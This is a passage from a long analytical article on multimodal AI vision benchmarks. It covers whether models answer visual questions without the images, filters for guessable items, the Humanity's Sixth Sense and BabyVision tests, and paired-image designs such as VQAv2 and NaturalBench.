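| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

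The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still high for tests of vision. This is especially striking for MMMU-Pro, which excludes the questions that text-only models of 2024 could answer.

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores are below 0.5, which contradicts the claim that blind accuracy exceeded the gain in every pairing. The blind figures come from a later part of the study and may reflect different prompts. Gemini 3 Pro also has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. If these scores came mainly from language knowledge, one would expect the strongest model to be the best at answering blind as well. (It may just have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.)

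Other benchmarks give much lower mirage scores. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart of MMMU, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%, so both mirage scores were below 0.5 even before any correction.

Free-text questions can reduce guessing further. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) took 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks and used another model to grade the answers. Six open models scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without. The six were fairly small, and larger models may answer more of the questions correctly without the images.

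Removing the answer options isn't always enough. On free-text questions from a large training collection, Ye and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without the images. The correction for chance is also imperfect. It treats chance as zero when there are no options, so a model that always answers "3" can appear to score above chance.

### Filtering out the guessable questions

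Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks fairer. The researchers first test every model in a comparison without images. They then delete each question that at least one model got right and test the models on the remaining questions with images. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions, along with the benchmark's training set if there is one, and delete any remaining questions that it answers correctly.

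The group used B-Clean without the extra step on three benchmarks, and it deleted about three quarters of the questions on each.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

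Many of the deleted questions may have been good, because one model's lucky guess is enough to remove a question. If three models guessed at random on a four-option test with no leaks, B-Clean would delete 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³).

Luck is only part of the explanation. If the three models' right answers on MMMU-Pro had been unrelated, about 250 questions would have remained instead of 428. The models tended to get the same questions right, as one would expect if those answers could be worked out from the text.

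The results on the remaining questions are the best evidence in the study that models do use images. None of the three models had answered any of these 428 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the image, but with it they got 67% to 73% right, which is too high for guessing to explain. GPT-5.1 got about 79% of the deleted questions right with images, only 12 points more than on the remaining ones.

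The sceptics' view fits MicroVQA far better than MMMU-Pro. With images, GPT-5.1 got about 75% of the deleted MicroVQA questions right but only 15.4% of the remaining ones, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. The text of the remaining questions may lead the model to a wrong answer even when it has the image. The filter may also have kept faulty questions, since a question with a wrong answer in the key is likely to survive it. ImageNet-Hard gathered mislabelled photographs in much the same way.

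Asadi and colleagues point out that the filter changed the models' order on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but after filtering they were only one or two points apart on roughly 400 to 500 questions, which is too close to rank them. GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro disappeared after filtering, which is a more meaningful change than the swaps.

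Korkut and colleagues criticise B-Clean for deleting questions where the image helps. They report that after filtering MM-AU, a model did 19.9 points worse with the video than without it. But this doesn't match their other figures, which put accuracy at 23.5% with the video and five points below chance, or about 15%, without it. By those figures, the model did 8.6 points better with the video. Their result for a second benchmark has the same problem. The criticism still makes sense in principle, because the filter ignores how much the image helps.

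They suggest scoring each question instead. The score rises when text-only models answer correctly and confidently, and falls when the video makes the right answer more probable. Deleting the high-scoring questions changed the video's effect on MM-AU from slightly negative to a gain of 7.4 points, but left only 836 of the 2,453 questions.

MMGist's filter is also less affected by lucky guesses than B-Clean. It deletes a question only if more than half of 40 answers given without the image are right, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 40.7% of the pool. Yuan and colleagues then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model got right with the image, leaving 7,262 questions.

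The 27 models tested scored 20.3 points lower on average on this smaller set, but their order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. The drop overstates the effect of blind guessing, because removing easy questions lowers every model's score. The stable order suggests that guessable questions inflate most models' scores by similar amounts. Guessable questions therefore weaken claims that a model has reached expert level more than claims that one model is better than another.

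### What a model does when it has the image

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, treats the Stanford results as evidence that models don't understand what they see. He expects jobs that depend on vision, such as architect or cartographer, to be safe from AI until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues make the narrower claim that current tests often can't show whether a model used the images. They say explicitly that they are not claiming models never use them.

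The main reply to the sceptics is that a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it is there. Someone could guess that an upside-down mug is drying without seeing the photograph, but might still look at the photograph before answering and change their mind if it showed a spider trapped under the mug.

Researchers had a similar argument about text a few years earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on part of this input and another on all of it. On a standard dataset, the partial-input model scored 70% and the full-input model scored 91%. The ratio is 0.77, about as high as the Stanford mirage scores.

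Srikanth and Rudinger then took examples that a simpler model could get right, often from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer. The full model answered 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples correctly in every category except one, where it got 42%. So it mostly used the context, even though much of the dataset could be answered without it. The equivalent test for vision changes the picture and keeps the question the same.

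A model tested without the image is also missing part of its usual input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that a model may behave oddly in this situation, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about its normal behaviour.

Another reply is that expert questions are supposed to require knowledge. A doctor who learns that a patient has smoked for 40 years and is coughing up blood will reasonably suspect cancer before opening the scan. Only 392 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions test perception. The rest ask for hypotheses or experiments, for which knowing biology should help. The Stanford study didn't measure how well experts do on these tests without the images, which would be useful to know.

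This is a good defence of the questions but a weaker defence of how people use the scores. If a model can work out a third of the answers on a visual benchmark from the text, its score partly measures knowledge, even if each question is reasonable. Asadi and colleagues add that a model that relied on the image would respond with a request for the image when it was missing.

Low accuracy without the image also does not prove that a test is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed that some shortcuts are visible only in the complete input. If every upside-down mug in a benchmark had been photographed in the same kitchen, a model could learn to recognise the kitchen and ignore the mug, and testing it without the image would not reveal this shortcut.

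## The view that models reason well but see poorly

A model that does use the image may still misjudge what it shows. Some researchers consider this the main weakness of current multimodal models, because the models pass exams written for experts but fail at things most people do at a glance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on MMMU-Pro in a comparison published with the launch of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). On a test of everyday visual judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, while people scored 93.1%.

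A model may be able to analyse a circuit diagram but have trouble following one line across another, which would be surprising in a student. A high reasoning score therefore doesn't guarantee the simpler abilities that the reasoning seems to require.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

The everyday test is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (HSS), which Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, built with the AI company Elorian. Its 522 items use 288 images and 234 video clips of up to 28 minutes (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The questions cover what happened before a scene, what will happen next, what would fit in a space, what someone in the picture can see, what people intend, and which pattern a scene follows.

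Reviewers rejected questions that needed specialist knowledge or calculation. They also rejected any that a sharp close-up would answer, because HSS is meant to test what people infer from a scene. "Seeing" here therefore includes inferences such as working out the layout of a room from a flat photograph.

Models answer in their own words. Claude Opus 5 grades each answer against a list of criteria without seeing the image, and an answer is marked correct only if it meets all of them. This requirement affects fewer than a third of items, since 71.5% have a single criterion. Each score is normally an average over three attempts.

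| | Overall | Images | Videos | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 28.5% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models in the paper. Gemini 4 Argon has since passed it on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two are effectively tied.

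Without the images and clips, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, which is very low by the standards of the benchmarks in the Stanford study. The prompt for this run told the model not to guess if it lacked information, which probably lowered the score, but a different prompt is very unlikely to have raised it close to 53.6%.

### A bookshelf and a flag

One HSS item shows a long shelf of law journals, photographed at an angle. The question is whether two more white volumes, about as thick as those already there, would fit in front of a light-blue book before the separator. GPT-6 Astra answered that the light-blue book is almost against the separator, which leaves too little space. The reference answer is yes, because the books have gaps between them and pushing them more upright would make room.

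To answer correctly, a person judges the thickness of the white volumes, allows for the angle of the photograph, adds up the gaps and remembers that the books can slide. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts.

The item has a weakness, however, because the question specifies one spot on the shelf, and someone could reasonably say that two books won't fit there. Elorian's shorter version asks only whether two more white books would fit on the shelf, which matches the reference answer better. It is also a yes-or-no question, so any models that get it wrong will give the same wrong answer.

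The flag item is harder to explain away. It shows a striped flag on a pole against an open sky and asks which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is toward the camera, but the same three models answered "from right to left across the frame" on every attempt. A flag streams downwind. When it streams toward the camera, it looks short and bunched up in a photograph, and a slight sideways drift can be easier to notice than its main direction. The models apparently gave the flag's direction in the flat picture instead of in the scene. Many wrong answers were possible, which makes it more telling that three models from three companies gave the same one.

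Elorian picked these examples for display, and GPT-6 Astra gets more than half of the full set right. Some of the other published items are debatable. One asks what caused debris to end up in a pile, and the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the image. GPT-6 Astra wrongly blamed an earthquake, but the question's wording does encourage naming a cause. Another asks whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough are taut. A good close-up might well show whether they are, in which case the reviewers' own rule should have excluded the question.

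### What the wrong answers have in common

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Claude attributed 53% to misperceiving something the image shows, 41% to missing or misreading something the image only implies, and just 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts.

These figures give only limited support to the view that models reason well but see poorly. Faulty reasoning accounted for 26% of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, but MMMU's questions require calculation and expertise that HSS leaves out, so any model would probably make fewer reasoning errors on HSS. The HSS breakdown is also best taken as a rough guide, because Claude Opus 5 sorted the errors without the images, using only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

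Models also tend to fail in the same way. On items that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models went wrong for the same reason. This is partly because the question limits the kinds of mistake models can make. If an item asks whether a sofa will fit through a door, most wrong answers will involve misjudging a size.

When many models fail the same item, the reference answer may be wrong, as it was for most of the ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers failed. The human results make this an unlikely general explanation for the failures on HSS. The paper's figures imply that people answered each of the 522 items once and missed about 36, while GPT-6 Astra would miss about 242 on a typical attempt. Even if faulty items caused all 36 human misses, more than 200 of the model's errors would remain unexplained.

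### BabyVision

HSS questions require both eyesight and inference about people and events. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested simpler skills, such as matching an object to its shadow, counting the blocks in a stack and following a line through a tangle. They took their 22 task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then collected similar images from the internet. Annotators wrote a question and a worked solution for each suitable image, and two experts had to agree on the answer. This produced 388 items, about a third of them multiple choice.

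Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% without tools. Results varied widely by type of task.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
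| Choosing the view from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 19.8% |
| Logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| All 388 items | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

In one line-following item, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each route curve by curve, but it switched from one line to another partway and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Yet Gemini scored 83.3% on a different type of line task, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero, so it could follow some lines through crossings.

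The comparison with children has attracted the most attention, but it uses only 20 items. Chen and colleagues gave these to 20 children in each of four age groups, all from a single school population. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

### Depth and outlines

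Zamir's group gave multimodal models several long-standing computer vision tests of basic skills, including finding objects, outlining them, estimating how far away each part of a scene is, and working out which way each surface faces. Programs designed for these tasks output a value for every pixel, but most multimodal models output only text, so the researchers broke each task into a chain of questions with text answers. To estimate depth, for example, one can mark two regions of a photograph, ask which is nearer, and combine many such answers into a rough map.

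None of the models came close to the best specialist programs on any task. They did notably better on recognition tasks than on geometric tasks such as depth, which fits the errors on the flag item. GPT-4o came first in four of the six tasks among models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. All the models in the study are now old, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

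OpenAI's o3 and other models that reason at length did better on the geometric tasks, which doesn't fit the idea that reasoning and seeing are separate. GPT-6 Astra also scored 8 to 16 points higher in each of the four areas of HSS at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest. Guo and colleagues conclude that HSS scores don't depend mainly on deliberation, and point out that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on questions about past events dropped from 64% to 50% between two of the higher settings. But there are only 50 such questions and the model attempted each once per setting, so the drop amounts to seven questions and could easily be due to chance.

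### Where the visual information gets lost

One proposed explanation is that the vision encoder captures the relevant information and the language model doesn't use it. Researchers can test this on open models by training a simple probe on the encoder's output. If the probe can identify the nearer of two objects but the full model can't, the information was available and went unused. If the probe also fails, the encoder probably lost it.

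LLaVA fits this explanation for naming objects, since a probe of its last layer picked the right ImageNet class far more often than the model's own answers did. That result doesn't show that newer models also hold unused information about depth or tangled lines. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI doesn't release the model's internal vectors.

Knowledge of what is normal may also override what the image shows. One HSS item shows a robot upside down with its wheels in the air and asks what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that the robot would need power and a program to turn the wheels. It didn't mention that the robot must first be turned over, though its answer would be sensible for most robots. A cleaner test is to alter a familiar object, for example by giving a mug two handles, and ask how many handles it has. A model that answers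 "one" is probably relying on what mugs are usually like.

Chen and colleagues argue that models see poorly because they turn the picture into something like a verbal description, which loses exact contours and can't keep two crossing lines apart. People instead compare shapes or follow a curve directly. The evidence is mainly the reasoning that models write out, such as Gemini's description of the lines to the bins. This is suggestive, but that reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer.

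The same team also adapted 280 of the items for image generators, which had to draw their answers by tracing the route or circling the odd one out. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got only 18.3% right and failed every maze and every item that involved connecting lines. Drawing should have helped if putting the answer into words were the main obstacle, so the result gives little support to the language explanation. It doesn't refute that explanation, because image generators are different models with weaknesses of their own.

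Information can also be lost before the language model receives it, especially in long videos. GPT-6 Astra receives at most 500 still frames per clip, or one every 2.4 seconds for a 20-minute film. When Guo and colleagues cut the limit to ten frames, the model's accuracy on videos fell from 51.7% to 33.8%.

They also ran four models on 388 of the items with tools that let a model crop, enlarge and resample the image or clip. One item uses a 20-minute film in which a man approaches a couple. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra answered that the man had noticed the woman peering at him through opera glasses. With tools, it found the relevant ten seconds, enlarged the picture and detected that she had dropped her handkerchief, which was only a few pixels wide.

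Across the four models, tools reduced missed cues from 154 to 110 and misidentified people or objects from 181 to 147. The models made these errors even though the evidence was in the file. The experiment can't show whether the encoder lost that evidence or the language model didn't use it, because enlarging part of an image helps in both cases.

Models often treat things that overlap in the picture as if they were next to each other in the scene, and tools barely reduced the number of these errors, from 102 to 101. In one item, a lightbulb hangs from the ceiling behind a man, and the question is where it would land if it fell. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly on all three attempts without tools. With tools, it measured the bulb's position precisely, drew a vertical line down the photograph and concluded that the bulb would hit the man on the head, after considering and rejecting the possibility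 that the bulb was behind him.

Guo and colleagues are right that zooming in on a flat image can't bring back depth, but people get the same flat image and score 94.9% on the physical and spatial questions. The photograph must therefore contain usable clues to depth, such as the lack of light from the bulb on the man's face, and models either miss them or give them too little weight.

### How the items were chosen

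A gap between people and models means less if a benchmark kept items because models failed them. This applies to *MME-CC*, which used leading models, including Gemini, to remove items that were too easy, were repetitive or didn't distinguish well between models. This cut the pool by about half. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the remaining items with 42.7%. If it could have answered all the removed items, its accuracy on the full pool would have been about 71%. The real figure is probably lower, because some items were removed for reasons other than being too easy.

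HSS doesn't appear to have this problem. People wrote 3,466 items, and reviewers kept 522 after three rounds. Models served only as test subjects and graders. The published account of how BabyVision was built doesn't mention filtering by models either.

The HSS selection may have widened the gap in other ways. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on every reference answer, which removed questions on which people would have disagreed and so raised the human score. They also removed many items whose answers were plainly visible, and models might have done well on those. Both rules make sense for a test of obvious inferences, but they limit the 40-point gap to a carefully chosen set of questions, so it doesn't measure visual judgement in general.

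The human score comes from 20 annotators, who would have answered about 26 items each. With one answer per item, the sampling error is around one percentage point, which is small next to a 40-point gap. The choice of annotators matters more, because they came from a professional annotation company and may be more careful than most people. Guo and colleagues say that the questions about people's thoughts and feelings measure agreement with the annotators rather than what the people in the pictures really thought.

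Elorian may also have a commercial interest in the result. Its website has a section on models, and a company that offers visual models would benefit if customers believed that the leading general models see poorly. This is a reason to check the items, which are public, rather than dismiss them. The choice of grader made little difference, since regrading five models' answers with OpenAI and Google models instead of Claude left the ranking unchanged and moved each score by less than four points.

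### Rising scores

The strongest argument against the view that models see poorly is that they are improving fast. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5% on HSS, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. OpenAI's models improved less evenly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%.

BabyVision scores rose even more. The best score was 49.7% in January 2026, and by July Kimi was reporting 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, close to the adults' 94.1%. Some of this rise is probably due to tools, because the newer models could write and run Python during the test, while those in the original study had no tools. A program can find the way through a maze by checking which pixels are connected, which isn't much like seeing. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the puzzles at least once in five attempts without Python and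 35% with it.

The table compares four models on three tests. Kimi reported the first two columns, and Guo and colleagues the last.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, no tools | BabyVision, with Python | HSS, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 81.2% | 23.5% |

The models rank in the same order on BabyVision and HSS, but Claude Fable 5 is third on MMMU-Pro. With four models, this could easily be chance. The scores are more informative than the rankings. Models that, using Python, nearly matched adults on children's puzzles still failed about two thirds or more of the HSS items. Doing well on one test of "basic" vision evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on another, which is the same objection that supporters of this view raise against expert exams.

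Training on similar puzzles could also raise scores on a test like BabyVision. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples in much the same way as the test items, to study the effect of training. A developer could do the same on a larger scale, and its model might learn to solve printed mazes without getting better at judging whether two more books will fit on a shelf.

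## Whether the image produced the answer

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is provided. A model can also ignore an image it needs, and will then often answer incorrectly.

The claim that an item can be answered without its image needs separate evidence from the claim that a model answered it without using the image. Asadi and colleagues' study of missing images mainly provides evidence about the first claim.

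### Training a blind model on the test

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer from the text alone, so it misses patterns that the model could learn but hasn't yet. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a New York University group proposes that designers look for such patterns before releasing a benchmark.

The group keeps only the text of the questions and answer options and splits the questions at random into five parts. It trains Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on four parts with their correct answers and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this with each part as the test, so every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option. For numerical questions, the model gets partial credit for coming close.

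Subtracting the same model's score before training separates what it learned from the test from what it already knew.

| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms filmed on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (general questions) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
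| Video-MME (general videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college exams) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains were calculated from unrounded scores. The CV-Bench figure is the least certain because it ranged from about 13 to 18 points when the group repeated the experiment.

The extra training can reveal a difference between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses, as a comparison with MMStar shows. MMStar's designers removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so both would have passed that test. The training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

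### Why templates and exams leak differently

A program generated most of VSI-Bench's questions from templates, such as one asking for the length of an object's longest side in centimetres. The same template recurs hundreds of times with only the object changed, so any regularity in the answers is easy to learn. More than half of the counting answers are "2". In the object-size questions, dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model that has learned the average hardly needs the video. CV-Bench has similar patterns. In its depth questions, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and bookcases are the nearer object in none of the 42 that mention them.

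MMMU's questions were collected individually from many textbooks and lecture notes, and the answer to one is little help with the next. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without the images, presumably because it had learned much of the subject matter from text. When Brown, Yang and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, scores without visual input rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

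Exam questions become easier to answer without the image as language models learn more about the world, while template-made tests become easier to answer that way as developers train on similar questions. Balancing the answers helps with template-made tests, but an exam question needs new wording or a picture whose content the text doesn't imply.

The division is imperfect, because the usual size of a dishwasher is also general knowledge. MMMU's near-zero result is only a lower bound. The researchers had just 847 multiple-choice questions to train and test on. When they counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities, training added 5.4 points.

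### Repairing VSI-Bench

The fold experiment shows only what a model could learn, because a model under test never gets the answers to the other folds. To find out whether ordinary training teaches the same patterns, the New York group trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a multimodal model for video, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from different rooms. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, without it. Someone who saw only the score with the video would probably have concluded that the model's spatial reasoning had improved.

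The group then wrote filters by hand for each type of question to remove those with predictable answers, such as questions about the size of an object that is close to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. On the remaining questions, called VSI-Bench-Debiased, the trained model scores 32.0 without the video and 48.7 with it.

| Questions | With video | Blind | Difference |
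|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement came from which questions were removed. But of the seven models, only the two with the highest blind scores saw the difference grow by more than three points, and for another it shrank by half a point.

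The repair is also incomplete. Training on the 10,000 template questions still raises the blind score on the repaired set by 11.7 points. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the repaired benchmark tests a different mix of skills. The group didn't rerun the fold experiment on the remaining questions to check whether the pruning had created new patterns.

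### Two photographs for one question

Researchers can test whether a model uses the image by keeping the question and changing the picture. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this with clip-art scenes, adding a second scene with the opposite answer for nearly every yes-or-no question.

Suppose the question "Is one of the mugs upside down?" comes with two photographs, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. A model that ignores the photographs and always answers the same question the same way will be right once and wrong once. Over many such pairs, it gets 50% of the answers right but never gets both answers in a pair right. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used accuracy on complete pairs for this reason.

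A model that guesses at random can do a little better. If it says "yes" with probability q, its chance of being right on a single photograph is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

and its chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A pair score well above 25% therefore means that the answers depend on the pictures. A score below 25% suggests that the model often repeats itself.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and produced VQAv2, the benchmark on which PaLI later scored 84.3%. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

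Balancing each question separately was important. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across a whole benchmark wouldn't help much, because a model could still learn that the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is nearly always "yes".

One of the better models of 2016, trained on the original *VQA* data, answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. Training it on the balanced data raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%, so the model still repeated its answer for about half the pairs.

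VQAv2 didn't remove the shortcuts completely. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable second photograph among the 24, often because the alternative is rare, like a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. The usual VQAv2 score also marks each answer separately instead of marking pairs together. A model that received only the questions still got 67% on the yes-or-no part of the official test, where it would have got about 50% if the answers had been perfectly balanced.

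### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) combines two photographs with two questions, chosen so that changing either the photograph or the question changes the answer. It uses pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and a similar model wrongly matched with each other's captions. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and the benchmark includes only those whose answers two people agreed on. The English part has 7,600 items, each with two possible answers.

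NaturalBench's builders had earlier run a simpler version of the fold experiment. They trained GPT-3.5 on the text of half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half without the images. On six older benchmarks it scored well above chance, and sometimes as well as LLaVA-1.5 trained with the images. On NaturalBench it never scored above chance.

The published scores also show how often a model gave both photographs the same answer. With only two possible answers, a model that repeats its answer gets exactly one of the pair right. If a is accuracy on single items and p is accuracy on pairs, the share of pairs with a repeated answer is therefore 2(a − p).

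| | Single items | Both photographs right | Same answer to both | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | about 5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 25% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 31% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 34% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 67.3% | 37.7% | 59% | 12.7% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Ignores the image | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

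GPT-4o scored 81.6%, but it gave the same answer to both photographs for a third of the questions. When its answers differed, they were nearly always correct, since it got both photographs wrong for only about 1% of questions. These models are from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may give the same answer to both photographs less often.

### A repeated answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image

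A model asked whether any mug is upside down might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the photograph with an upside-down mug and 0.7 for the one in which every mug is upright. It would answer "yes" both times and fail the pair, even though the change of photograph moved the probability in the right direction.

NaturalBench tested for this by changing the threshold for answering "yes". Normally the model answers "yes" when "yes" is more probable than "no". For each pair of photographs, NaturalBench instead set the threshold so that the two answers had to differ. The model was then right if "yes" was more probable for the correct photograph, which would happen half the time with random guessing. GPT-4o's pair score rose from 65% to 94%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose from 38.6% to 86.2%.

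Most of the failures therefore came from a strong preference for one answer, such as "yes", and not from a lack of information about the picture. A failed pair doesn't prove that the model could not see the picture. This does little to help a user who uploads one photograph and has no second one to compare it with. The builders acknowledge that moving the threshold in this way changes the task.

A model can also fail a pair because of poor vision. The NaturalBench photographs are pairs that CLIP confused, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, so the pairs are probably unusually hard for it.

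Balanced pairs can reveal one-sided behaviour, but they can also hide it. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) examined a component of BLIP-2, an older model, that classifies whether a caption fits an image. Its accuracy was a little over 60% on a benchmark's balanced pairs, but it rejected 77% to 87% of the correct matches in a larger pool of images and captions. Reporting error rates separately for matches and mismatches helps, because the average can look fine when one of the rates is very high.

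### Changing only the relevant part

Two photographs usually differ in more than the detail that determines the answer, so a model could still rely on the background. Several newer tests therefore change only one thing in an image.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object a question asked about with something else, so that a model should no longer answer "yes". LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B 35% of the time. The relevant part of the picture evidently influenced these models' answers, but less than it should have.

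Other tests use images that contradict what people would expect. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that three open models scored 35% to 37% on counterintuitive items, while models averaged about 80% on ordinary ones. Some of that gap could exist because strange images are harder to interpret. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) addresses this by separating wrong answers that would be right for an ordinary version of the object from other mistakes.

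*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gradually blurred a region of each image and measured how much the models' responses changed. Items on which blurring hardly affected one model tended to be those on which it hardly affected another, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 across 15 pairs of models. In the pairs examined closely, errors were most common on items where blurring had little effect on either model. Whether a model ignores the image therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the item.

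*Evidence-RL* (2026) intervenes inside the model, replacing the visual tokens for the region that contains the evidence with an average value, then checks whether the answer loses support. This test is more specific than removing the whole image, because a model can depend on the image but rely on the wrong part of it.

Editing an image can introduce cues that reveal the answer, just as text can. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) examined benchmarks in which some questions have no answer. In one of them, the builders had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A small classifier given only the images could tell the answerable tables from the unanswerable ones with over 99% accuracy.

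### Signals inside the model

If a model answered from the text, its internal state might contain a trace of that. Ben-Levi and colleagues, who suggested that models can form a false internal image, looked for such a trace using what they call Mirage Probes.

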